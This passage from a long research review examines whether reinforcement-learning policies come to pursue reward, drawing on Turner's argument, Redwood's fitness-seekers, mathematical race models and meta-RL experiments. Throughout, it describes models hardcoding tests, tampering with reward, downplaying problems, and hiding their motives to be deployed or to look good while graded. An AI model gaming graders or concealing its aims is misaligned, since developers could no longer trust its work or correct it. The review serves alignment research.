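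Hiding the reward signal doesn't prevent a model from learning reflexes that earn reward or from pursuing reward flexibly. Reflexes form through changes to the weights, and flexible pursuit requires only some idea of what the grader will score highly, which a language model can get from its training data and the wording of the task. The two may also become harder to distinguish. A commenter on the essay suggested that more varied training would make the reflexes more sophisticated, as they come to use whatever the model has already inferred about its situation.

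### Turner's defence of the narrower claim

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tasks often enough that many people thought Turner had been wrong. He drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed, but then decided that the cheating had little to do with his claim. Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition of "reward hacking" had covered two different behaviours. In reward optimization, a system tries to increase the numerical reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible value. In specification gaming, it scores well through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests. Turner argued that the observed cheating was almost purely specification gaming. He had made the same distinction in an earlier comment, posted as TurnTrout, where he described a model that cheated this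 way as optimizing for things like passing the tests.

Turner's best evidence was an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude in stages to alter its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a general tendency to tamper, but much weaker evidence against reward-seeking in the wider sense, since a model could choose all its answers to get a high score without changing the grading code. Turner acknowledged that no experiments had tested for reward optimization without tampering, and that nobody knows how to reliably determine why a model acted as it did.

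Some cases are also hard to classify as either reward tampering or specification gaming. One reader described a model that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to report zero. The model tampered with its reward if the timer is part of the reward function, but it gamed the specification if the timer is only an input to that function, like a camera. Another reader asked why the difference should matter, since a deployed model usually has no reward value to overwrite. One answer was that developers who expected a true reward optimizer would work much harder to protect the reward function from interference.

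A model's chain of thought does not settle its motives either. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", Turner allows four readings. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or it may be repeating the way AIs talk in the text it has read. It may want the reward as a means to some other goal, or it may value the reward for its own sake. The 2022 essay argued against only the last of these. OpenAI found that reasoning about graders increased during capabilities training without any sign of a malicious persona, and likewise described this reasoning as hard to classify as a final aim or a means.

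Neither a human reader nor the learning algorithm can distinguish these motives. If the sentence comes before a high-scoring answer, the update makes the sentence more likely, whichever motive produced it. The motives matter later, when the model has an opportunity to get the reward without doing the work.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. First, models have been trained on many texts claiming that clever AIs always pursue reward, and a model that comes to regard itself as a clever AI may imitate that behaviour. Second, language models have turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, so a developer who wanted one to prioritise reward could probably just tell it or train it to. Third, as described above, training can strengthen thoughts about reward that a model acquired in pretraining.

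The second ground concerns what someone could do on purpose, so it has little bearing on a design meant to prevent accidents. The other two do bear on it, and hiding the reward number from the model prevents neither. Reinforcement strengthens the thought only if it leads to higher scores, so a better grader would weaken this effect. Through imitation, a model could play the reward-hungry AI even if that never raised its score, although training would tend to discourage the role if it lowered the score.

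Even so, Turner predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimizer, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. A peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication would have to describe a system that meets three conditions:

- Offered a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks.
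- It acquired this preference through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The last condition is stricter than Turner's original definition of a reward optimizer, which concerned only the choice. It is also hard to apply. A model that knowingly gives human graders a fluent but false summary deceives the process that assigns its reward, yet Turner would presumably call that specification gaming.

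His second prediction concerns whether reinforcement learning alone can produce such a system. It resolves yes only if the first prediction does and at least one further finding supports it. Researchers might replicate the result in a model trained without any text about AI, including descriptions of reinforcement learning, reward hacking and alignment. They might show that the result persists after they reliably remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI. Or a credible analysis might trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning and rule out imitation.

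The model without AI text is the most informative of these because it would partly restore the ignorance that the 2022 argument relied on. Ordinary text is full of exams, judges and performance reviews, so the model would still understand being marked by someone with particular tastes. The criteria also don't specify whether the model observed its reward during training. A model that had never read about reinforcement learning could still learn the concept from scores in its context. An experiment on the value of hiding the reward would therefore need four models, one for each combination of AI text included or excluded and reward shown or hidden.

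### Goals close to reward

A model that has no interest in reward might still pursue something close to it. In January 2026, Redwood Research argued that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find a wider family of "fitness-seekers" just as plausible. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. Other models might want a high score from the reward model, or to do well by whatever criteria their developers use in training. Still others might want their developers to select and deploy them, even if that meant getting less reward.

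Another member of the family cares only about the return on its current action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow that action, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Language-model training normally gives a single reward at the end, so if $\gamma$ is 1, every action in the episode has a return equal to that reward. A model that optimises for its return on each action would then behave identically throughout training to one that optimises for the episode's reward, so training could not favour either model based on its scores.

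Redwood considers these goals as plausible as reward-seeking because each is a single, simple aim that applies across many tasks and leads to high scores. They don't require the extra reasoning of a schemer, which must repeatedly conclude that a high score serves some distant purpose. Training never exercises the part of that reasoning that determines when to stop cooperating, so Redwood suspects that part may degrade.

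Hiding the reward from a model removes only goals tied to a visible signal, such as raising a number on a display. The model can still aim to pass a hidden set of tests, or to be the version its developers release, because it can learn from reading that tests and releases exist.

The neighbouring goals can lead to different behaviour when the reward is freely available. Redwood describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully give a model full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container. In theory, a reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum even though this would reveal its motives, because it cares only about the current episode. A model that wanted deployment would refuse, to keep its motives hidden. Turner's first criterion has the same weakness, since a model that wanted above all to be selected might complete the task, decline the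 free reward and so appear harmless.

Hiding the reward may even make one problem harder to notice. If a model has received scores throughout training, their absence after deployment is a clue that nobody is grading it any more, and hiding the reward removes that clue. Redwood suggests that some fitness-seekers would act as though they were in training however much evidence they had against it, because a model that behaved worse whenever it wrongly thought it was unobserved would lose reward. A model that never saw scores has less of this evidence, so its good behaviour may last longer, and developers may find it harder to learn what that behaviour depends on.

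Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misbehaviour in current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, though it is still somewhat incoherent. Its examples include hardcoding test cases, training on the test set and downplaying problems. Hardcoding alone is weak evidence, because Redwood does not count rote tricks as fitness-seeking. A varied set of tricks that all make the work look better to a checker is stronger evidence.

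That piece also proposes describing the reward honestly in the prompt instead of hiding it. If a model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward, developers could redirect it this way with little or no further training. This depends on the model trusting the description, and it gives the model more practice in considering what the grader will reward. But a model that is going to guess at the reward anyway may be safer if its guess is correct.

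### Which version of the claim survives

A language model can pursue a reward it never observes, because it has a concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts. The claim that a policy cannot do this was already doubtful for any agent that can form a concept of something unseen.

Whether a policy is likely to pursue a hidden reward depends on what counts as pursuing it. In Turner's narrow sense, a reliable preference for reward over a completed task, it is still a reasonable bet that the policy will not. The case for this used to rest partly on the agent's ignorance of reward, but now rests mostly on how rarely models have tampered with their reward when they had the chance. In the wider sense, choosing behaviour based on what the model believes the grader rewards, there is no longer a good general argument that the policy will not pursue reward. That kind of reward-seeking can develop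 wherever a model can anticipate a grader's mistakes and sometimes thinks about them.

The objection weakens, but does not refute, the claim that a model is less likely to pursue reward when the reward is hidden than when it is shown. A model that receives scores can correct its guesses about the grader within an episode. It may also learn a general skill of reading a score and adapting to it, as the bandit-playing network of Wang and colleagues did, and apply that skill to new graders. Hiding the reward prevents both. This helps most when the grader has arbitrary quirks, which a model would struggle to guess, and least when the grader's weaknesses are common knowledge, such as favoring confident, well-formatted answers, because a language model has already read about those.

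## Mathematical models of when training favours reasoning about reward

The two-weight calculations so far varied only how often the policy makes each choice. In real training, the policy's skills also improve, and an agent that plans can compare outcomes it has never tried. Several mathematical models include one of these complications. This section starts with planning agents because hiding the reward helps least with them.

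### Agents that rank plans by predicted reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse planning agents. In these diagrams, arrows connect the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means that one variable causally affects another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable to get more reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. Such a path makes the motive possible but not certain.

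Their running example is a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The two settings start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Two special tiles flip the settings between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them. If the agent walks over the tile where the user stands, both settings take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

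Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. If the agent leaves the settings alone, it can earn 2 per step by delivering both rocks. If it first flips the diamond setting, it can deliver everything and earn 3. An agent that ranks plans by the reward it expects to receive will flip the setting. It will also avoid the user, because the user's correction would limit it to at most 1 per step.

An older proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber removes the agent's motive to flip the setting. At time $k$, the agent evaluates every future state with its current reward function, so it maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \theta_k)$ instead of the sum of $R(S_t; \theta_t)$. Under the current settings, delivering everything is worth 2 − 1 = 1 per step and delivering just the rocks is worth 2, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the setting. Turner's trash-collecting robot leaves its reward button alone for the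 same reason.

This agent may still resist correction. If it foresees that new settings would change its later choices, it will avoid the user to preserve the old ones. Everitt and colleagues show that it loses this motive too if it plans as though its present settings would govern all its later choices. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

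None of this requires the agent to observe its reward. Hiding the reward deletes the dotted arrow from each reward to later decisions, but leaves the solid path from a decision, through the settings, to a later reward. In the paper's simplest diagram, the agent knows the reward function in advance and decides using only the current state, so there is no such dotted arrow to delete. Past rewards become useful inputs when the agent is unsure what the reward function is. Hiding them can keep such an agent from learning what earns reward, but doesn't help with an agent that already knows or can work it out.

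AIXI, the theoretical perfect reasoner mentioned earlier, is the limiting case. Marcus Hutter, one of Everitt's co-authors, proposed it in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its experience, discards those that contradict what it has observed, and gives each remaining program $q$ a weight that halves with every extra bit of the program's length $\ell(q)$. It then follows the plan with the highest weighted total of future reward:

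$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)} \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t(q, \pi)$$

Here $r_t(q, \pi)$ is the reward that program $q$ would return at step $t$ if AIXI followed plan $\pi$. The formula counts a reward from tampering the same as a reward for finishing the task. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what perfect planning towards received reward would involve.

AIXI takes the reward as an input and would have no evidence about future rewards without it. In a practical planner, one network can learn to predict reward from recorded episodes, while a search procedure uses those predictions to compare possible futures and a separate policy network suggests moves for the search to consider. Even if designers keep every reward out of the policy network's inputs, the system as a whole will still choose the future with the highest predicted reward, because that is the quantity the search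 maximises.

### Learners that fill in missing rewards

A learner can also build a model of rewards that it never receives. In a monitored Markov decision process, a separate monitor determines at each step whether the agent gets its reward or a blank. The agent's objective includes both the rewards it observes and those it does not.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that waters eight plants in a room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one version, the monitor that lets the robot observe its reward works only in the left half of the room. They trained a neural network to predict reward from the observed cases and, at the same time, trained the robot on the network's predictions. The robot watered plants about equally well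 in both halves.

They then added cacti, but only to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus reduced the reward by 1, which the robot never observed, and it watered cacti about as often as plants even though they looked different. The robot was pursuing a guess about its reward. That guess was accurate where the unmonitored half resembled the monitored half, but wrong about cacti.

The theory also covers rewards that the agent never observes. It classes these cases as "hopeless", because any behaviour could be the best one under some reward function that fits the evidence. This result doesn't support hiding the reward from a language model's policy, because the learner still receives every reward during training, whereas in the hopeless case the learner doesn't receive it either. The watering experiment also gives limited evidence about what a policy would do on its own, since the researchers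 supplied the reward-predicting network.

### A race between local habits and reasoning about reward

A language model trained by policy gradient has no built-in search over predicted rewards. It learns to reason about reward only if training reinforces that reasoning more than the alternatives. Alex Meinke modelled this competition in *Physics of RL* (2026).

The model sorts episodes into two kinds. In a reward-seeking episode, the policy thinks about how the grader will judge its work and acts on that. In any other episode, it relies on local habits, meaning whatever it has learned to do on that task. This definition of reward-seeking is broad enough that, as Meinke told a reader, a perfectly well-behaved system could count as a reward-seeker. The model therefore does not predict whether a policy would tamper with its reward as the rock-pushing agent does.

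Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the policy on each task:

- $p$ is the probability that it reasons about reward.
- $r$ is its expected reward when it does, which Meinke calls the reward-seeking skill.
- $l$ is its expected reward when it does not, the local skill.

The expected reward on the task is $pr + (1-p)l$. Behind the three numbers are three unbounded ones, $z$, $x$ and $y$, which training adjusts and which an S-shaped function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and likewise for $r$ and $l$. For a single task, a reconstruction of the update rule from Meinke's verbal description is

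$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha_p\, p(1-p)(r-l), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_r\, p\, r(1-r), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_l\, (1-p)\, l(1-l)$$

The first equation is the same as the two-button formula except for a constant. Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it gets more reward than habit does, and this change is slow while such reasoning is rare. In the other two equations, each skill improves only in the episodes that use it. The constants $\alpha_p$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_l$, which Meinke calls learnabilities, set the speeds of these changes. Both skills can reach 1, so a policy can in principle get a perfect score without ever reasoning about reward.

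Meinke focuses mainly on policies that start with a very small $p$, where local habits get nearly all the practice. Reward-seeking can still win if it starts out more skilled and the habits are slow to catch up, or if it improves fast enough on the rare occasions when the policy tries it to overtake them. Otherwise the habits catch up, $r - l$ turns negative, and training begins to reduce reward-seeking.

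Adding tasks affects what training favours, because learning on one task can transfer to others. If training reinforces the thought "what will the grader check?" on a coding problem, the same thought may become more common on a maths problem, while a trick for one video game may be useless in the next. In the model, if there are $N$ identical tasks and a fraction $c$ of each improvement carries over to every other task, the learnability $\alpha$ becomes $\alpha[1 + (N-1)c]$. Each of the three quantities has its own $c$, so a larger set of tasks gives the biggest boost to whatever transfers best. Meinke hypothesises that reasoning about reward transfers well, and that more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely.

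### A worked case, and the straight line

In this example, the reward-seeking skill starts at 0.8, the local skill starts at 0.5, and the policy reasons about reward in 1 percent of episodes. Every learnability is 1. The tendency to reason about reward transfers fully between tasks, and neither skill transfers at all.

While $p$ is small, the reward-seeking skill barely moves, and the local skill climbs at a rate of $l^2(1-l)^2$. It takes about 6.5 units of time to get from 0.5 to 0.8. Over that time reward-seeking's lead shrinks from 0.3 to nothing and averages about 0.128. The average lead multiplied by the time gives the total push that each task contributes:

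$$\int_{0.5}^{0.8} \frac{0.8 - l}{l^2(1-l)^2}\, dl \approx 0.83$$

Rearranging the first equation shows that, while $p$ is small, $1/p$ falls at a rate of about $N(r-l)$. It starts at 100 and falls by about $0.83N$ before the habits catch up. With one task, it falls to about 99.2, so reward-seeking has grown from 1 percent of episodes to 1.008 percent when its advantage runs out. With 50 tasks, reward-seeking reaches about 1.7 percent. With about 120 tasks, the total fall approaches 100, so $1/p$ becomes small and reward-seeking takes over.

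Meinke calls the smallest sufficient number of tasks the critical diversity. If the starting probability is 0.1 percent, $1/p$ has to fall from 1,000, and the critical diversity is about 1,200. At 0.01 percent, it is about 12,000. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires about ten times as many tasks, so a log-log plot of critical diversity against starting probability is close to a straight line.

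Meinke found a nearly straight boundary for identical tasks, then ran simulations in which tasks differed in starting skill, learnability and similarity to one another. The number of tasks ranged from 1 to 10,000, and transfer weakened as tasks became less alike. The boundary was again nearly straight, with similar slopes for three ways of arranging the tasks. Only the slopes mean much, because Meinke rescaled the distances between tasks to keep the critical diversity in a convenient range.

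### What hiding the reward changes

Rewards enter this model only through the updates, so showing or hiding them can affect the outcome only by changing the starting values or the speeds. Most of the starting probability comes from pretraining, which hiding the rewards does not change.

Suppose a policy with scores in its context reasons about reward in 1 percent of its first episodes, and hiding the scores cuts this to 0.1 percent. In the worked case, training on 500 tasks would turn only the first policy into a reward-seeker, while training on 5,000 would turn both into reward-seekers. Hiding the reward multiplies the critical diversity by a fixed factor, so a developer who keeps adding tasks will eventually exceed the higher threshold.

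A starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero for any number of tasks, as with Turner's blueberry. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the underlying point that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates. A very small probability can also amount to zero in practice, because real training samples a finite number of episodes, whereas the equations treat $p$ as a smooth quantity. If reward-seeking starts with a probability of one in a billion and the run has 100 million episodes, it will probably never occur, and there will be nothing to reinforce.

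Hiding the reward might also make reasoning about reward less effective, because the policy cannot check its guesses about the grader. If the reward-seeking skill starts at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the total push per task drops from 0.83 to 0.34, and the critical diversity at a 1 percent start rises from about 120 to about 300. The critical diversity rises to about 3,000 when this is combined with the tenfold drop in starting probability. If the guesses start out no better than habit, reward-seeking has no initial advantage and can win only by improving faster.

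All of these figures depend on how quickly a rare behaviour grows. In the equations above, it grows in proportion to the square of its frequency. In the replicator dynamics, a standard alternative from evolutionary game theory, it grows in proportion to the frequency itself. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) summarises this rule as "Grow what is above average". Plain policy gradient on the two-button policy follows the squared rule, whereas the natural gradient, a variant that measures each step by how much it changes behaviour, follows the replicator rule.

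Under the replicator law, $z$ rises at the rate $N(r-l)$ however rare reward-seeking is. If local skills improve as before, about 6 tasks are enough for a policy that starts at 1 percent and about 9 for one that starts at 0.1 percent. Hiding the reward would then achieve very little. The squared law predicts Meinke's nearly straight boundary, but experiments would need to test whether large language models follow that law.

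### When the starting mix decides the outcome

Geodesic Research, a group that tries to give models a well-aligned starting point for reinforcement learning, published a simpler model. It has one task and a few possible actions, with a softmax weight for each. Every weight changes in proportion to how often the policy takes the action and how far the action's reward exceeds the average:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

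Suppose two actions earn the same reward and a third earns less. The first two have the same advantage over the average, but the more common one gets the larger update, so its lead keeps growing. Geodesic credits the first proof of this to Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

The same mathematics applies to motives. A policy might complete coding tasks because it wants to help the user or because it wants a high score. If both motives produce equally good work during training, they earn the same reward, and whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate. Geodesic's simulated runs had identical training curves but behaved differently in situations outside training. In this model, a design that made the score-seeking motive rarer at the start would have a lasting effect, because training would make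 it rarer still.

The rule behind this result may not hold for the algorithms now in use. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses GRPO, a common method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The paper finds that the ratio between two equally rewarded solutions stays roughly constant apart from random drift. Geodesic expected GRPO to behave much like its own rule, but warned that the exact dynamics depend on the softmax weights it assumed. If the ratio stays constant, training preserves the starting mix of motives without amplifying it.

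When one option earns more reward than another, a head start for the lower-earning option may only delay the other from taking over. In Geodesic's example, honest attempts succeed 80 percent of the time because the remaining problems are too hard for the policy, while a hack always gets full marks. Suppose the policy starts with 10 percent honest attempts, 1 percent hacks and 89 percent failures, for an average reward of 0.09. The honest weight grows at a rate of 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.09) = 0.071, much faster than the hacking weight, which grows at 0.01 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.009. Later, when failures have disappeared and the mix is 99 percent honest attempts and 1 percent hacks, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, so their weight falls and the hacking weight rises until, given enough training, hacks take over.

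That outcome differs from Meinke's model, where local habits can catch up with reward-seeking and permanently remove its advantage. The honest attempts in Geodesic's example stay at 0.8. So a low starting probability protects a policy permanently only if honest work can come to earn as much reward as pleasing the grader. This is possible when the policy is still learning a task it can master, but not when the grader accepts bad answers to problems the policy can't solve.

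Chance also affects the outcome, because each training step uses a limited sample of episodes. In Geodesic's simulations with small samples and large steps, training sometimes ended in hacking even though the same starting points led to honest work without sampling noise. A few hacks in the first steps were enough to turn training towards hacking.

### Objections to the race model

One reader of *Physics of RL* wanted the model to include the training and capacity each strategy uses, and explained that this could favour either habits or reasoning about reward. Learning a separate habit for every task uses up training and capacity, so one general strategy of reasoning about reward might need less of both and win from almost any starting point. But reasoning about reward might depend on task-specific skills. Knowing that the grader measures speed does not make a policy able to write fast code.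 If the policy has to learn to write fast code anyway, reasoning about the grader adds to the training and capacity it needs.

In the worked case, suppose the extra reasoning lowers reward by 0.1, for example through a penalty on long responses. The lead then runs out when the local skill reaches 0.7, the total push per task falls to 0.34, and the critical diversity rises to about 300. Meinke had already named length penalties as an exception to the claim that reward-seeking always scores well.

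The model also assumes that practice without thinking about reward does not improve the reward-seeking skill. Meinke considers this unrealistic and suggests a version in which reward-seeking episodes benefit from local skills but not the other way round. Reward-seeking would then win more easily, because it would no longer fall behind as local skills improved. The outcome would depend on whether anticipating the grader increased reward on net.

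A second objection is more serious for the hypothesis about diversity. The reader who asked for a cost also pointed out that arithmetic, checking one's work and reading the instructions carefully all generalise well across tasks, and none of them is reward-seeking. The model counts all such skills as local, and the worked case assumed that local skills do not transfer. If a tenth of each improvement in local skill carries over to every other task, habits also speed up as tasks are added, and the total push cannot exceed ten times its single-task value. In the worked case $1/p$ would then stay above about 92, and no number of tasks would let reward-seeking take over. If all three quantities transferred equally, adding tasks would speed everything up without changing the result.

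The prediction that diverse training produces reward-seekers depends heavily on how much better reasoning about graders transfers than ordinary competence does, and nobody has measured this in a large training run. Meinke thinks it would be hopeless to extract such quantities from existing runs. The proposed alternative is to build small test cases from language models, in which researchers deliberately create a skill gap and raise the starting probability by finetuning. They could then measure transfer directly and check whether a policy trained on more tasks needs less of a boost before reward-seeking takes over.

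## Experiments on agents trained from scratch

Turner's 2022 argument was about networks that start from random weights, with no pretraining on text. Small game-playing agents are still trained this way, so experiments on them can test the argument without the objection that pretraining text raises.

### Which reward the agent follows

Evan Hubinger proposed the most direct test in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), a list of project ideas from his time at OpenAI. Researchers would train an agent that observes, at each step, the reward from the previous step. After training, they would make the observed reward differ from the real one and measure which of the two the agent maximises. Hubinger wanted the agent's network to have memory so that it could track rewards over several steps.

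Suppose the agent collects fruit, and only apples earn reward during training. At test time, the researchers make the reward shown to the agent go up for pears instead. If the agent keeps collecting apples, its goal is stored in its weights. If it switches to pears, it has been using the displayed reward to find out what to do.

Hubinger calls the first case internalisation and the second modelling. An agent that has purely internalised its goal should either keep doing well by the old reward or become confused and do badly by both the old and new rewards. An agent that purely models its goal should do well by the new reward and badly by the old one. Hubinger was more interested in the second result, because a goal that refers to something outside the agent could make the agent easier to correct. The agent could also be deceptive, serving that outside thing only to avoid being replaced. The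 test would not distinguish these two possibilities.

The proposal includes two comparison agents. One never receives its reward as an input, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. The other receives, before each move, the reward for every available action. In a simple task, that agent could do well just by choosing the largest number, without learning anything about apples, and it would probably still choose the largest number after the numbers were altered.

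Nobody appears to have published an experiment with this design. A 2023 survey, *Large Language Model Alignment*, still listed it as a proposal four years later and described empirical studies of inner alignment as scarce. Atrey and colleagues' Amidar experiment came fairly close, since it changed the displayed score after training. But their agent was a feed-forward network with no memory between steps, and a random or frozen score gave it no new reward to switch to.

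### Agents that learn from the rewards they observe

The nearest completed work comes from meta-reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues (2016) and *RL²* (2016) both used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network on a series of related tasks. *RL²* describes the training algorithm, which changes the weights, as a slow learner. The fast learner is a computation inside the network that keeps its state in the activations and continues to work after the weights are frozen.

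*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the fast learner develops without anyone programming it, because training maximises the total reward over several episodes of the same task. A network gets the most total reward if it quickly learns what the current task rewards and then exploits it.

One of Wang and colleagues' tasks shows how the network uses the numbers it receives. The task had eleven arms and allowed five pulls per episode. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, and one target arm, which changed at random between episodes, gave 5. The eleventh arm gave a reward between 0.1 and 1 that encoded the target's position, so 0.2 meant arm 2 and 0.7 meant arm 7.

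The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, then pulled the target four times. Its first pull earned 0.55 on average, whereas a random pull among the other ten would have earned 1.4. Over the whole episode, this plan earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the other arms one by one until the target is found.

The network gave up reward on the first pull to get information, then used the resulting reward of 0.2 to locate the arm that paid 5. If researchers had changed that 0.2 to 0.7, the network would presumably have gone to arm 7 and earned 1 per pull instead of 5. In Hubinger's test, this would count as following the observed number, even though the network would be using the number only to locate an arm.

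### Altering the reward input after training

Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) came closer to Hubinger's test a year before he proposed it, though they were studying the brain, not AI safety. They theorized that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to run a learning algorithm of its own. In their simulation, a recurrent network received as input its prediction error, the difference between the reward it got and the reward it expected. They wanted to reproduce a two-lever experiment in which animals chose a lever less if dopamine was blocked when it delivered food, and more if dopamine was triggered when it failed to deliver.

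Wang and Kurth-Nelson froze the network's weights, then raised or lowered its prediction-error input after particular choices. The network's preferences shifted in the same direction as the animals' had, away from the lever that actually gave reward and towards the one that only seemed to.

This looks like Hubinger's modelling result, but the network had no other way to learn what the levers delivered. A driver whose fuel gauge is stuck on full will pass petrol stations on an empty tank, but that doesn't show that the driver cares more about the gauge than about fuel. To test whether an agent values the signal itself, researchers would need to give it a second source of information about the outcome, such as a view of the food, and then make the signal conflict with that source.

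*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) offers better evidence that an agent can adapt to a reward signal without valuing it. The researchers studied a small transformer that chooses among five arms 500 times, with its past choices and rewards in its context. They trained it from random weights by supervised learning, using the best action as the correct answer. The network learned to use rewards to find the best arm, even though no reward ever reinforced its actions.

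An attacker then falsified the observed reward on 40 percent of the steps. The network's regret (the true reward it lost by not always choosing the best arm) rose from 11.5 to 59.4. Further training against such attackers, still with the truly best arm as the correct answer, reduced regret under attack to about 24. The retrained network had learned to treat the displayed number as evidence that might be false. It did no better than the original network when the distortion was random, so what it had learned was fairly specific to attackers.

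How a network responds to its reward input therefore depends on what its training made that input useful for. If the input is always accurate, a network that tries to maximize it will behave identically to one that uses it to find the best arm. The two behave differently only when the input is wrong, and then the second network can learn to rely on it less.

The attack also illustrates a practical benefit of hiding the reward, since an attacker cannot mislead a deployed policy by falsifying rewards it does not receive. Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that earlier research on reward poisoning focused on training because an ordinary policy's behaviour does not depend on rewards at test time.

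### Gwern's objection

Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the claim fails even for these methods, because they can train a network that contains a different, reward-optimising learner.

Gwern's example is a choice between two arms, where the left one gives a reward and the right one doesn't. A simple network with no inputs learns to go left. If the arms are then swapped, it keeps going left and needs many more training updates to change. Gwern agrees that this network isn't trying to get reward. He contrasts it with a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input and is trained with the same algorithm through many swaps. After a new swap, the recurrent network goes to the wrong arm perhaps five times, gets nothing, and abruptly changes to the other one, even though its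 weights are frozen. Gwern says this network has learned a model of the environment, including how likely a swap is, and uses that model to maximise reward.

He credits the example to Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist who co-authored both Wang papers and later described their results in an interview. AI safety researchers discussed the interview at length because it seemed to show a learning algorithm appearing inside a network without anyone intending it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning researchers consider this basic and unsurprising.

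The experiments support much of what Gwern says about the inner learner. Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their network on a task in which each of two first moves usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes leads to the other move's stage. Suppose a move leads to the unusual stage and earns a reward there. A learner that repeats rewarded moves will make the same move again, while one that takes into account how the stages are connected will make the other move, which leads to the rewarded stage more often. The network made the other move, although the algorithm that trained it was of the kind that repeats rewarded moves. Its prediction errors also closely matched those of a planning algorithm, with an r² of 0.89, and had no relation to those of a non-planning one.

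Gwern is right that we can't infer what a trained network does from what its training algorithm does. He notes that evolution doesn't plan, yet it produced people who plan how to win at Go. It is harder to establish whether the inner learner has reward as its goal. Gwern points out that a rule such as "repeat the last action if recent rewards add up to more than five, otherwise switch" could replace the recurrent network in the swapping task and save a great deal of computation. That rule would respond to a swap in much the same way, and few people would say that it has reward as its goal. The two-step task excludes rules as crude as this one, but a network could still be using reward only to work out which stage is currently the good one.

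Turner's definition of a reward optimizer doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on a choice between reward and the task, and in a bandit the task is to collect reward.

The objection matters less for whether to hide the reward than for Turner's general claim, because the inner learner needs evidence about reward. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance on both the two-step task and the bandits. Gwern's argument is therefore a reason to keep rewards out of a policy's inputs if the policy will train on many tasks with different rewards.

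An agent could get around this protection in two ways. Wang and Kurth-Nelson note that any input that reliably accompanies the reward, such as the taste of juice, would work in place of the reward itself. An agent that can observe the outcomes that earn reward can therefore learn from those instead. More speculatively, Gwern suggests that a large network with no memory and no reward input, trained continuously through enough swaps, might settle into weights from which a fixed number of further updates flips its choice. The weight changes would then serve as its memory. The idea is not far-fetched, because MAML, an existing training method, looks for starting weights from which a few updates are enough to learn a new task. But Gwern's mechanism wouldn't work in a frozen policy, because it requires training to continue during use.

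### Agents that come to prefer colours and shapes

In the Wang experiments, the rewarded action changes from one episode to the next, so the network has to keep checking which action is rewarded. A policy that is always rewarded for the same thing doesn't need to check. For example, Mikulik's imaginary agent learned to seek red things because the exit door was always red. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained real agents in a similar way and measured what they pursued afterwards.

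The mazes are eight squares by eight, with a new layout for every episode. Each contains a goal object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each earlier step gives a reward of −0.1. The agent observes only an image of the maze, and the reward never appears in that image. Its network starts with random weights and has no memory. However, the policy and critic share their visual layers, so features that help predict reward could still reach the policy.

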